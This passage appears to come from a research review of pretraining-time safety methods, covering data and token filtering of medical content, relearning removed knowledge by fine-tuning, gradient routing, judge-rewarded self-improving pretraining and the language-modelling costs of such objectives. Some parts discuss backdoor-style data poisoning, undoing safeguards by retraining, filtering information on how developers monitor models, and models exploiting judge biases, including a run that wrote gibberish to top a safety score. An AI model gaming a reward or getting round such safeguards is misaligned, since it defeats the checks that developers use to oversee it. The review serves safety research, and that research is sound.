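Earlier studies found that models pretrained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity, and in one case complied more often with harmful requests after further training. Rathi and Radford tested whether removing medical content from the pretraining data causes a similar problem. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

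Only token removal beat the unfiltered baseline. The model trained with it refused health questions about twice as often as the baseline, without a notable increase in refusals of everyday requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to distinguish the two.

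Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easier to learn when the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain the weaker result for loss masking, since those models had seen medical tokens as context. In a further test that supports this explanation, small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models got larger. But the token-filtered models were much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers than both the ordinary and the document-filtered models. Token-filtered models can learn that a question is medical, but not easily which kind of medicine it concerns, so a developer couldn't train them to refuse some medical topics and discuss others.

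### Relearning medicine

Anyone with a filtered model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford measured how many medical tokens a filtered model needed in fine-tuning to match an unfiltered one of the same size. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many.

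Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison with their own models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. They also tested a penalty that interrupted training on document-filtered text every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. The table shows the changes in loss relative to an unfiltered model at the largest size. The question columns show the change in loss on the correct answers to exam questions.

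| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Medical tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Token removal raised the loss on medical questions 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but it also raised the loss on biology questions 2.3 times as much. At these settings, it removed more knowledge without being more precise. This suggests that the advantage of token filtering depends on the threshold and the test. It doesn't refute Rathi and Radford's sweep, because Glarou and Jaggi used only one threshold per method at this size and measured biology loss on exam questions, whereas the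 sweep measured it on research papers.

Gradient ascent gave the best protection, although it badly damages finished models when developers use it alone. The 50 ordinary steps between penalties presumably repair most of the damage to other subjects. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text, so a determined person could still restore the knowledge with little training. After a longer attack, the loss on medical questions was about the same as after token removal.

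The compute slowdown grows with model size, but larger document-filtered models were no harder to retrain. They took 0.13 million tokens to recover at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion.

### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by randomly flipping a share of their classifier's labels. Even their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens, and flipping 5% of its labels raises that to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the classifier was poor.

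The earlier analysis of masking helps explain this sensitivity. Masking an insult stops the model from predicting it because other words follow the same context in unmasked text, but in a sentence about heart surgery every plausible next word may be medical. If a random tenth of those words are left unmasked, their relative frequencies don't change, so the ideal optimum is the same as with no mask at all. The filter then works only because too little medical text remains for the model to reach that optimum, and a model that learns more from each example needs less text to reach it.

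Researchers therefore disagree about what happens at larger scales. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) argue that bigger models will need more accurate classifiers. They cite research on data poisoning, in which a roughly constant number of malicious documents was enough to change a model's behaviour, whatever its size. Learning a planted trigger is much simpler than learning medicine, so the two may not scale alike. Rathi and Radford saw no such need for greater accuracy up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they acknowledge that capable enough models might learn from the few examples the filter misses.

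Their remedy for a poor classifier is to lower its threshold so that it catches nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. They argue that a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In their runs of up to 521 million parameters, lowering the threshold brought the models closer to the best trade-off but also made them worse at everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered web text eventually gave a lower loss than every quality-filtered version, and that the crossover came earlier in larger models. This is a reason for caution about the remedy, since discarding text may harm a large model more than a small one.

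Coarse labels did less harm than random errors. When Rathi and Radford trained the token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, it still learned to pick out medical tokens, and models trained with this filter were only slightly worse. They also trained large token and document classifiers on labels from much weaker ones. Only the large token classifier outperformed the weaker classifier that supplied its labels.

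### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A developer can let the model learn from medical text but control which parameters learn from it, instead of keeping the text out of training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach, in which the type of text determines which parameters it can update. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training then treats three kinds of text differently.

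| Text | What the model computes with | What the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as harmless | The network without the reserved part | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | The whole network |

Training uses the ordinary likelihood loss throughout. Afterwards, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. If there were no reserved parameters, text labelled as unwanted would update nothing, which is the same as filtering it out.

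The main benefit is tolerance of missed labels. Once the reserved part has specialised in the unwanted subject, unlabelled text on that subject also tends to update it, because the network is already using that part to predict such text. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the finished model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

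They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, treating biology as the unwanted subject. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so higher numbers mean more lost ability.

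| Held-out articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

In Rathi and Radford's terms, 99% is a 100-fold slowdown and 96% is a 25-fold slowdown. Gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. On everything else, it lost the equivalent of 5% of training compute, whereas the filtered models improved because they used their full training budget on the remaining articles. Gradient masking was no harder to undo than the strict filter, since both took about 92 million biology tokens of fine-tuning to reach the unfiltered model's level. Shilov and colleagues compared their method only with document filters, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would beat token filtering.

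A developer can also serve two groups of users with a routed model by keeping the reserved part for people with a legitimate need. But the model learned biology poorly under the settings that removed it best, and even before removal it had in effect lost 85% of its compute on biology. Roland and colleagues use a separate add-on module for each subject. In an 800-million-parameter model, these modules matched data filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and they removed far more than filtering did when only some of the data had labels.

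Routing has to start early because the gradient-masking rule keeps new knowledge out of the original parameters but doesn't remove knowledge they already contain. When *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the rule to a model that had finished pretraining, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge after the new parts were removed. Filtering also works better when it starts early. It was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began masking tokens 40% of the way through training.

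### From knowledge to behaviour

The benefit of starting early should carry over to behaviour such as toxicity, since the 2023 comparison also found that feedback worked better from the start of pretraining. The easily produced token labels might carry over too. Wang and colleagues marked every word of a toxic sentence, and their unlikelihood penalty made the model worse at predicting ordinary Reddit text. A token classifier trained on the same sentence labels might learn which words make a sentence abusive and leave the harmless ones unmarked.

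The scaling result is less likely to carry over to toxicity. A model can't answer medical questions without enough medical text, but it needs very little knowledge to be abusive. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter greatly raised the loss on toxic documents, yet the model still continued many toxic prompts with toxic text. A large compute slowdown on toxic text would therefore not show that a model had stopped producing it. In the NVIDIA study of toxicity labels, filtering worked only slightly better in the largest model than in the smaller ones. That filter removed little text, so the evidence is weak, but the improvement with model size was much smaller than Rathi and Radford found for medicine.

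The refusal result probably won't transfer to abuse either, as Rathi and Radford explain. A medical term is unfamiliar to a model trained without medicine, but a model trained without abuse has still seen nearly all the words that abusive people use. To recognise abuse, it has to judge how the words fit together, which is easier if it has read some. Token removal, which worked best for filtering out medicine, would take away the context that let Wang and colleagues' models recognise toxicity without writing it.

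Rathi and Radford nevertheless expect their results to extend to filtering against misaligned behaviour, for example by removing stories about scheming AI systems or information about how developers test and monitor models. Their expectation is more plausible for information about testing and monitoring, which a model has to learn from somewhere, than for a general tendency to deceive.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested routing more directly on behaviour, in models of up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. Its monitors consistently missed some kinds of bad behaviour. It froze the pretrained model and confined the updates to small add-on modules, so removing a module can remove only what the later training added.

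## Rewarding the model's own continuations during pretraining

Every pretraining loss described so far scores text from a corpus, so the model gets no direct feedback on its own writing until fine-tuning. Several groups have recently added this feedback to pretraining by having the model continue passages of ordinary pretraining text and including a score for the continuation in the loss. In a method from Meta, the score comes from another model that judges qualities people want, such as safety. Methods from NVIDIA and Tencent reward the model only for predicting the corpus better.

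### One step of Self-Improving Pretraining

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, describe the Meta method, which they call Self-Improving Pretraining. It needs a strong model that has already finished its own training, including the alignment stage. This teacher helps to train a new model, which could later teach the next one. A training step works as follows:

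1. A program cuts a document into a prefix and a suffix, which is the next 128 tokens.
2. The teacher may rewrite the suffix to make it safer or better written. The prefix stays as it was.
3. The model in training writes its own continuations of the prefix, up to 16 of them.
4. The teacher judges the candidates, which can include the original suffix, the rewrite and the model's attempts.
5. The model trains on the result.

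Because the prefix is unchanged, the model still reads abusive text but learns to continue it civilly. Filtering out the document would also remove this practice.

The judge scores safety, quality and factuality. For safety, it answers yes or no. For quality, it compares every pair of candidates and picks the more coherent one, or the better one if both are coherent. A candidate's quality score is the share of comparisons it wins. For factuality, the judge checks a candidate against the original suffix and gives 1 if it finds no false statements, 0.5 if it finds possible ones and 0 if it finds definite ones. Tan and colleagues always combine the safety or factuality score with the quality score.

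Suppose the model makes three attempts. Attempt A wins both its comparisons but is unsafe, B wins one and is safe, and C wins none and is unsafe. Their total scores are 1, 1.5 and 0. In the main version of the method, the model trains with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer the best attempt, B, to the worst, C, and does not use A. In a simpler version, which Tan and colleagues call reward-filtered likelihood, the model trains on B alone with the ordinary likelihood loss.

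### Results from a checkpoint

Most experiments continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 2,000 steps, with 256 prefixes per step. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, judged quality and factuality. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, judged safety. The quality and factuality runs used SlimPajama, a cleaned web corpus. The safety run used documents from the less filtered RedPajama corpus that contained swearing or came from blocklisted sites.

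The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-OSS-120B preferred a model's continuation to the starting model's. The benchmark column averages eight multiple-choice tests.

| Further training | Win rate | Benchmarks | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 47.6 | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary loss, SlimPajama | 49.0 | 46.8 | 44.0 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary loss, RedPajama | 54.5 | 47.9 | 40.8 | 75.5 |
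| Rewarded for quality | 86.3 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Rewarded for factuality and quality | 84.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| Rewarded for safety and quality | 73.6 | 49.1 | 38.0 | 91.1 |

All three rewarded models improved on the benchmarks, whereas heavy filtering usually lowers such scores. More than half of the safety gain also appeared in the model that had no safety reward, so the safety test seems to partly measure general coherence. The model rewarded for safety, however, ended up less factual than it started.

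The safety gain was largest on text similar to the training data. The share of safe continuations rose from 68.0% to 93.4% on RedPajama documents, but only from 39.5% to 49.0% on the harmful requests in XSTest. XSTest is a set of prompts that tests whether models can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that users do not always want safe text, for example when writing a villain's dialogue, and suggest adding control tokens like those in conditional training.

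### Results from scratch

To test whether starting earlier would help, Tan and colleagues reset the same model to random weights and trained it for 21,000 steps, with one attempt per prefix and the reward-filtered likelihood loss. They still measured win rates against the pretrained Llama model.

| Training from random weights | Win rate, ordinary prefixes | Win rate, unsafe prefixes | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
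| Original suffixes | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
| Rewritten suffixes | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Better of original and rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
| Better of own attempt and rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

Having a judge compare the model's own continuations with the rewrites greatly improved quality on ordinary prefixes, but for safety it added less than one point over using the rewrites without a judge.

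These models were badly undertrained. If the batch size was the same as in the other runs, they learned from about 690 million tokens, a fifth of what Korbak and colleagues used for a model with a tenth of the parameters. Even the most basic of them scored higher on safety than the fully pretrained Llama model (85.2 against 76.9), probably because incoherent text is rarely harmful. The experiment shows that the method can train a model from random weights, but not how it would affect a model trained long enough to write well.

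### Which parts produce the gains

Tan and colleagues tested parts of the method separately in the safety setting, starting from the pretrained model.

| Training | Win rate, ordinary prefixes | Win rate, unsafe prefixes | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on rewrites, no judge | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Likelihood on one own attempt, no judge | 2.0 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Likelihood on the better of rewrite and one attempt | 49.0 | 51.8 | 85.0 |
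| DPO, rewrite and one attempt | 60.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 |
| DPO, original and 16 attempts | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |
| DPO, original, rewrite and 16 attempts | 72.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 |

The run that scored best on safety did not use the rewriter. Training on rewrites is still the way to make a model safer that takes the least compute, since ordinary likelihood training on them gave two thirds of the full method's safety gain without a judge or any generated attempts. However, the rewrites improved quality only slightly.

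The two runs that used a rewrite and one attempt allow a direct comparison of DPO and reward-filtered likelihood. DPO gave much better text, especially after unsafe prefixes, but a slightly lower safety score. The losses differ in that DPO also lowers the probability of the worse candidate, which seems to explain most of the quality gain.

In the quality setting, the win rate also rose with the number of attempts, from 69.9% with two to 75.5% with four, 84.3% with eight and 86.3% with 16. Tan and colleagues stopped at 16 because of the compute required.

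### What the judging costs

The model writes 16 attempts at each suffix, or 16 tokens for every corpus token in it, and the judge then compares the attempts in pairs. Sixteen attempts make 120 pairs, so a suffix of 128 tokens needs almost one comparison per token. The quality run processed 512,000 suffixes, so the judge, a 120-billion-parameter model, would have made about 61 million comparisons even if it judged each pair only once. At the same rate, a corpus of a trillion tokens would need nearly a trillion comparisons.

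Comparing each attempt only with the original suffix reduces 28 comparisons to eight when there are eight attempts, but it lowered the win rate from 84.3% to 72.1%. Using a smaller judge saves more compute. The 8-billion-parameter judge ran on the same eight-GPU machine as the model in training, while GPT-OSS-120B needed separate machines.

Tan and colleagues concede that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining. They argue that it may still be better in the long run, because developers are running out of new text and need ways to turn extra computation into better models. They don't test this argument against a baseline that uses the same amount of computation for ordinary training. At present the method looks more practical for the end of pretraining than for all of it.

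### Rewards for predicting the corpus

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, also use reinforcement learning on ordinary text, but they reward the model's reasoning. At a chosen position, the model writes a chain of thought and then predicts the next corpus token. The reward is

$$r=\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{thought})-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without the thought. If a thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is $\log 2.5$, or 0.92. The update changes only the probabilities of the thought's tokens.

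This training on a billion tokens raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on maths and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal compute, which the Meta study did not do. Their method used 170 million tokens and reached 43.4 on a related average, while ordinary training used 6 billion tokens and reached 38.0.

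In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2025) reward a model for predicting whole sentences. The model reasons about a passage and writes what it expects to come next. Another model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. The researchers first briefly instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base so that it could follow the task. Training with the reward then raised its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 31.3% to 39.4%.

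Neither reward involves human preferences. A thought that helps the model predict an insult gets the same reward as one that helps it predict the next line of a proof. The target is still the corpus, as in likelihood training, so these methods can make a model better at reasoning but do not train it to be less toxic. Both methods also start from pretrained models, like most of the Meta runs.

### Reinforcement learning as likelihood training

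Ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning use different losses, so a developer who wants both has to decide how to combine them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (October 2026) argues that the two can share one loss. Take a reward $r(y)$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $s(c)$ be the chance that the model answers prompt $c$ correctly. Since the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$,

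$$s(c)=\sum_y p(y\mid c)\,r(y),\qquad \nabla\log s(c)=\sum_y \frac{p(y\mid c)\,r(y)}{s(c)}\,\nabla\log p(y\mid c)$$

The fraction is the distribution of the model's own answers with the wrong ones removed and the rest scaled up to add to one. The right-hand side is therefore the gradient of an ordinary likelihood loss on the model's correct answers. For example, if a model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, each correct answer has a weight of 4 in the loss and each wrong one has a weight of 0. Corpus text has a weight of 1 and can go into the same batch.

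The more common objective, maximising the average reward, has the same form but multiplies each prompt's gradient by $s(c)$, so a question that the model gets right 80% of the time counts eight times as much as one it gets right 10% of the time. For scores between 0 and 1, the weight is proportional to the score.

The loss is thus the same weighted likelihood as in RWR, but with a linear weight instead of an exponential one. The text comes from the current model rather than a fixed corpus, so the effect of the weighting compounds from one update to the next. Because the equivalence with likelihood training holds only within each step, unpenalised reward maximisation can still collapse onto a single answer.

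The argument also covers only part of the Meta method. Reward-filtered likelihood fits the argument exactly, with a weight of 1 for the continuation the judge prefers and 0 for everything else. DPO doesn't fit, because it lowers the probability of the rejected text and the shared loss allows no negative weights. Judging by the Meta ablations, leaving out that part of DPO could reduce quality a lot.

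The experiments support the claim that mixing in corpus text restrains reinforcement learning. A model with 760 million parameters trained on maths problems while up to 5% of its tokens came from a varied corpus of web text, code and reasoning. Its loss on held-out text from that corpus fell below the starting value, whereas training on the corpus first and then on maths alone raised the loss. None of the KL penalties tested did as well, and the strongest one substantially lowered maths accuracy. In a second set of runs, on puzzles with a model of 124 million parameters, mixing gave higher accuracy than separate stages at the largest computing budgets but lower accuracy at intermediate ones. A program could check nearly all the answers in these experiments, so they don't show what happens when the reward comes from a fallible judge of something like tone or safety.

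### Errors of the judge

A toxicity classifier that scores a corpus can only mislabel sentences already in it. When the model writes the text, it can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores highly. Suppose a judge always prefers continuations with a neat closing sentence, and 5% of the model's continuations have one. If the judge picks the best of 16 continuations, at least one will have such an ending 56% of the time, so the preferred text in 56% of the training pairs will have one.

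Tan and colleagues found a similar bias. They tested several Llama and DeepSeek models on pairs containing a real continuation and a version that another model had deliberately made worse. The models tended to choose the continuation that seemed more complete over the one that fitted the context. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy above 90%, but the test text had been made worse in the same way as the training text, so the fine-tuned model may miss other faults.

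Judge models also differ in how often they find falsehoods. The researchers asked three models to look for false statements in 200 real continuations from SlimPajama, without a reference text. GPT-OSS-120B found definite falsehoods in 21% of them, GPT-4o in 2% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in none. Showing the judge the original suffix helps, and the training runs did this. But the judge is prompted to assume that the suffix is accurate, and the suffix comes from the web, so the judge may check continuations against false claims.

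A model can score well on a reward that measures only one quality while writing useless text. The model that trained on its own attempts without a judge wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols and scored 99.5 on safety, the highest score in the comparison. The quality score that Tan and colleagues add to the other two guards against this, but not against text that is fluent, harmless and empty. Li and colleagues had a different problem with a judge that only had to compare meanings. Their first rule required a prediction to match exactly one sentence of the real text. Sentences vary widely in how much they contain, and the model often wrote the content of several at once, which the rule counted as wrong. When they instead accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the real continuation, results on maths tests improved.

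In the quality run, GPT-OSS-120B both judged the training text and graded the finished model, using the same prompt. The 2023 comparison had a similar weakness, since it used Detoxify for both training and testing. Models trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge give a fairer figure. With eight attempts, such a model won 72.1% of its comparisons, against 84.3% for one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this gap must come from better judging, since the second model also did slightly better on the multiple-choice tests (51.1 against 49.6). The rest may come from the model learning GPT-OSS-120B's preferences. However, in a later safety experiment by the same group, the model trained with the smaller judge handled XSTest's harmful requests better (82.0% against 73.5%), even though GPT-OSS-120B did the grading.

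The factuality scores are the hardest to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, has a much higher benchmark average than the 1.4-billion-parameter starting model (63.1 against 47.6) but a much lower factuality score (26.3 against 42.3). It did better than the small model on TruthfulQA, which is multiple choice, but on HaluEval, a set of questions, dialogues and summaries, the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred its answers in only 8–15% of comparisons. The grading prompt includes an instruction not to penalise generic answers, so a model that makes fewer claims may do well. The most trustworthy evidence of better factuality is on TruthfulQA, where the rewarded model's score on one version of the test, graded without a judge, rose from 22.4 to 27.7.

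Tan and colleagues have since taught models to judge their own text, which would remove the need for a separate judge when the model is used. The model writes a continuation, then a short critique and a verdict of safe or unsafe. In the first attempts, the model learned to write safer text, so nearly all its training examples had the same verdict, and it labelled more than 90% of a balanced test set safe. Training only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation fixed this, and accuracy reached about 86%. In the safety runs, the model still learns its verdicts by imitating the teacher, so it learns the teacher's mistakes too. The skill also transfers poorly between subjects. A model that learned to check its own maths answers did no better than chance at judging its science answers.

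## How much of the language-modelling cost is unavoidable

A model trained with preference scores can predict ordinary text worse than one trained with plain likelihood for two reasons. Its target differs from the corpus, so it would predict the corpus worse even if training were perfect. Training also falls short of the target, because a method may discard text, mislabel it or learn from it inefficiently. Only the first effect is unavoidable, and it is tiny when low-scoring text is rare.

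### The cost of the target itself

The unavoidable cost is the KL divergence from the data $d$ to the tilted target $q$. Since $q=d\,e^{R/\beta}/Z$, the ratio $d/q$ equals $Z\,e^{-R/\beta}$, and averaging its logarithm over the corpus gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,q)=\log Z-\frac{\bar R}{\beta}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward in the corpus. In the example with 2% bad sentences and $\beta=1$, $\log Z$ is −0.0127 and $\bar R$ is −0.02, so the divergence is 0.0073 nats per sentence. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) If sentences are 20 tokens long, this is about 0.0004 per token.

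*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. By that formula, a rise of 0.0004 in the loss is equivalent to training on 0.07% less text, for a model with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens, as in the 2023 comparison. Few experiments could detect a rise that small. Wang and colleagues report a perplexity of 10.82 on unseen Dolma text, with a margin of 0.03, and the same rise in loss would increase that perplexity by only 0.004.

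The language-modelling cost grows as the model writes fewer bad sentences. The table shows the lowest possible cost, in nats, for each rate of bad sentences, assuming sentences are independent. A model reaches this minimum when it keeps the relative frequencies among good sentences, and among bad ones, the same as in the corpus.

| Bad sentences the model writes | Cost per sentence on unfiltered text | Cost per token | Change on a good sentence | Change on a bad sentence |
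|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% (β = 1) | +0.007 | +0.0004 | −0.013 | +0.99 |
| 0.2% | +0.028 | +0.0014 | −0.018 | +2.3 |
| 0.02% | +0.073 | +0.0036 | −0.020 | +4.6 |
| None | unbounded | unbounded | −0.020 | unbounded |

Loss on good sentences falls slightly in every row, so whether overall loss rises or falls depends on the share of bad sentences in the test set, as it did for the model that mutes an insult. At $\beta=1$, overall loss is unchanged when 1.3% of the test sentences are bad.

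In theory, a model trained only on good text has an unbounded loss on bad text, but in practice the loss is finite because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero and the model generalises from similar harmless text. Training on text that passed DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter raised the loss on the most toxic documents from 2.62 to 3.52.

The increase in language-modelling loss is a little larger if bad sentences are clustered. Suppose they all occur in hostile threads where half the sentences are bad, and the model still writes such threads as often as they appear in the corpus. Reaching the same overall rate of 0.75% then raises the loss by 0.010 nats per sentence instead of 0.007.

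The divergence is larger when scores vary across all text. If sentence rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, or 0.5 nats per sentence at $\beta=\sigma$. That is 0.025 nats per token, about 70 times the divergence in the 2% example. Scoring whole documents of 500 tokens would reduce it to 0.001 nats per token. Developers can therefore remove a rare fault with almost no increase in language-modelling loss, but asking for better text in every sentence raises the loss noticeably, even with perfect training.

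### Costs that better training could remove

The measured increases in loss are often much larger than these. DeepMind's strictest filter raised the loss on the least toxic documents by 0.17 per token. The filter kept 22% of the corpus, so a model that perfectly matched the distribution of the remaining documents would spread its probability over fewer texts. Its loss on any document that passes the filter would be 1.5 nats lower than that of a model that perfectly matched the whole corpus. The entire rise must therefore come from what the trained model failed to learn from a smaller and less varied set of documents.

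| Avoidable cost | Losses that suffer from it | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost text | Filtering; masking, which loses targets but keeps context; RWR and AWR at small β | Plain likelihood on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random |
| Repeated text | Filtering with a fixed token budget | Filtering with fresh documents in place of the repeats |
| False positives | Mainly unlikelihood; filtering to a lesser extent | Adding known errors to accurate labels and measuring the loss on good text |
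| Fewer or noisier updates | RWR and AWR | Plain likelihood with the same batch size and learning rate |
| Broken context | Token removal, cutting out sentences, conditional training | The same labels with the marked text visible or hidden; labels assigned at random |

**Lost and repeated text.** Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh and repeated text. Their fitted formula for the loss is

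$$L=1.35+\frac{205}{N^{0.283}}+\frac{16{,}597}{(D+\eta D')^{0.435}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of fresh tokens and $D'$ the number of repeated ones. The factor $\eta$ is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one, and it depends on the other three quantities.

If the 2023 filter kept half of the documents, its model trained twice on 1.66 billion tokens. The formula then gives $\eta\approx0.95$, so the repetition would have raised the loss by only about 0.014 per token. Training on that half once would have raised it by 0.42. The estimate is rough, since the formula's typical error for repeated data is 3.5% of the loss, or more than 0.1, but it suggests that repetition caused little of the increase in loss. Larger models benefit less from repeated text. Extrapolated to 7 billion parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the formula gives a repeated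 token about 72% of the value of a fresh one.

Removing text can also improve a model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained models on the most predictable documents in a corpus, repeated up to a fixed budget. On C4, this filter helped a model with 4.2 billion parameters but not one with 2.8 billion, whereas on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, it helped both. The control should therefore remove text at random, because a comparison with the full corpus mixes the harm of having less text with the benefit of having less noise.

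In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly marks a predictable harmless word one time in ten. With unlikelihood at $\alpha=1$, these false positives increase the ideal model's language-modelling loss by 0.080 nats each time the context occurs, compared with 0.00006 nats under masking. If one token in 200 were like this, false positives would increase an unlikelihood model's loss as much as the whole preference does in the 2% example.

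The measured gap is even larger. On harmless Reddit text, Wang and colleagues' unlikelihood model had a per-token loss 0.044 higher than their masked model's, even though perfect training with accurate labels would have lowered both models' loss on that text.

Rathi and Radford came close to the right experiment when they flipped labels at random, but they reported the effect on medical text, which they wanted the model not to learn. The same runs could be used to measure how much the flips raise the loss on all other text. Random flips would miss systematic errors, such as a classifier's bias against a dialect, so an experimenter also needs to measure the loss separately for each group of speakers.

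RWR's large batches may have hurt it in the 2023 toxicity runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, very large batches performed poorly and the best batch size was consistently near 64, the size Korbak and colleagues used for the ordinary model. Training an ordinary model with RWR's batch size of 1,024 would show how much of RWR's poor GLUE score came from the batch size.

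Random variation between pretraining runs, which the 2023 error bars leave out, can also look like a decline in language-modelling performance. *When Less is More* (2023), a study of data pruning that also used models with 124 million parameters, trained at least nine models from scratch for every variant. At that size, repeating the 2023 comparison with several runs per loss should be feasible.

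Loss masking and token removal use the same labels, so comparing them isolates how much language modelling suffers when words are hidden from the model's context. The comparison is imperfect because hiding medical words also removes knowledge that would help a model predict text about biology.

The labels added in conditional training can also distort the measurement. Korbak and colleagues measured KL divergence with a single good label per GPT-3 text, but an ideal model would expect a label before 99% of sentences. It would therefore lose $\ln 100=4.6$ nats on every later sentence, about 630 times the loss from the target in the 2% example. Korbak and colleagues left a few sentences unlabelled in training because they suspected a similar problem. The penalty disappears if the scoring code blocks the label tokens and rescales the other probabilities. Their sampling code does this, but they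 don't mention doing it when scoring. If they didn't, the conditional model was probably better than its KL suggests.

### KL from GPT-3 and perplexity

KL from GPT-3 is biased towards plain likelihood, but the bias seems to have been small in practice. In earlier experiments, Korbak and colleagues got very similar results when they used InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, as the reference model. The bias may have been small only because the models missed their targets, since a model that met a strict threshold exactly would have an infinite KL. KL therefore can't rank methods that come close to a strict target.

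Perplexity on held-out text has the same problem in a milder form, and the choice of text matters even without preference scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured validation perplexity on C4, RedPajama gave better results on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, but the order reversed when they measured perplexity on a collection of 100 programming languages. Comparing a filtered corpus with the original on a single validation set could mislead in the same way.

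*Brevity is the soul of wit* (2024) found that a model trained without the longest half of the code files generally had worse perplexity on long files. With limited training, it had the best perplexity on short files, which resemble the problems in HumanEval, and the best benchmark results. With more passes over the data, it overfitted on files of every length. Averaging perplexity over all files would have hidden the worse results on long files.

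For preference scores, reporting the loss on clean and unfiltered text separately addresses this problem. The loss on clean text measures damage to what the developer wants to keep. The loss on unfiltered text combines that damage with the intended change, and the calculation above can estimate how much of that loss the target accounts for.

### Whether loss predicts ability when the objective changes

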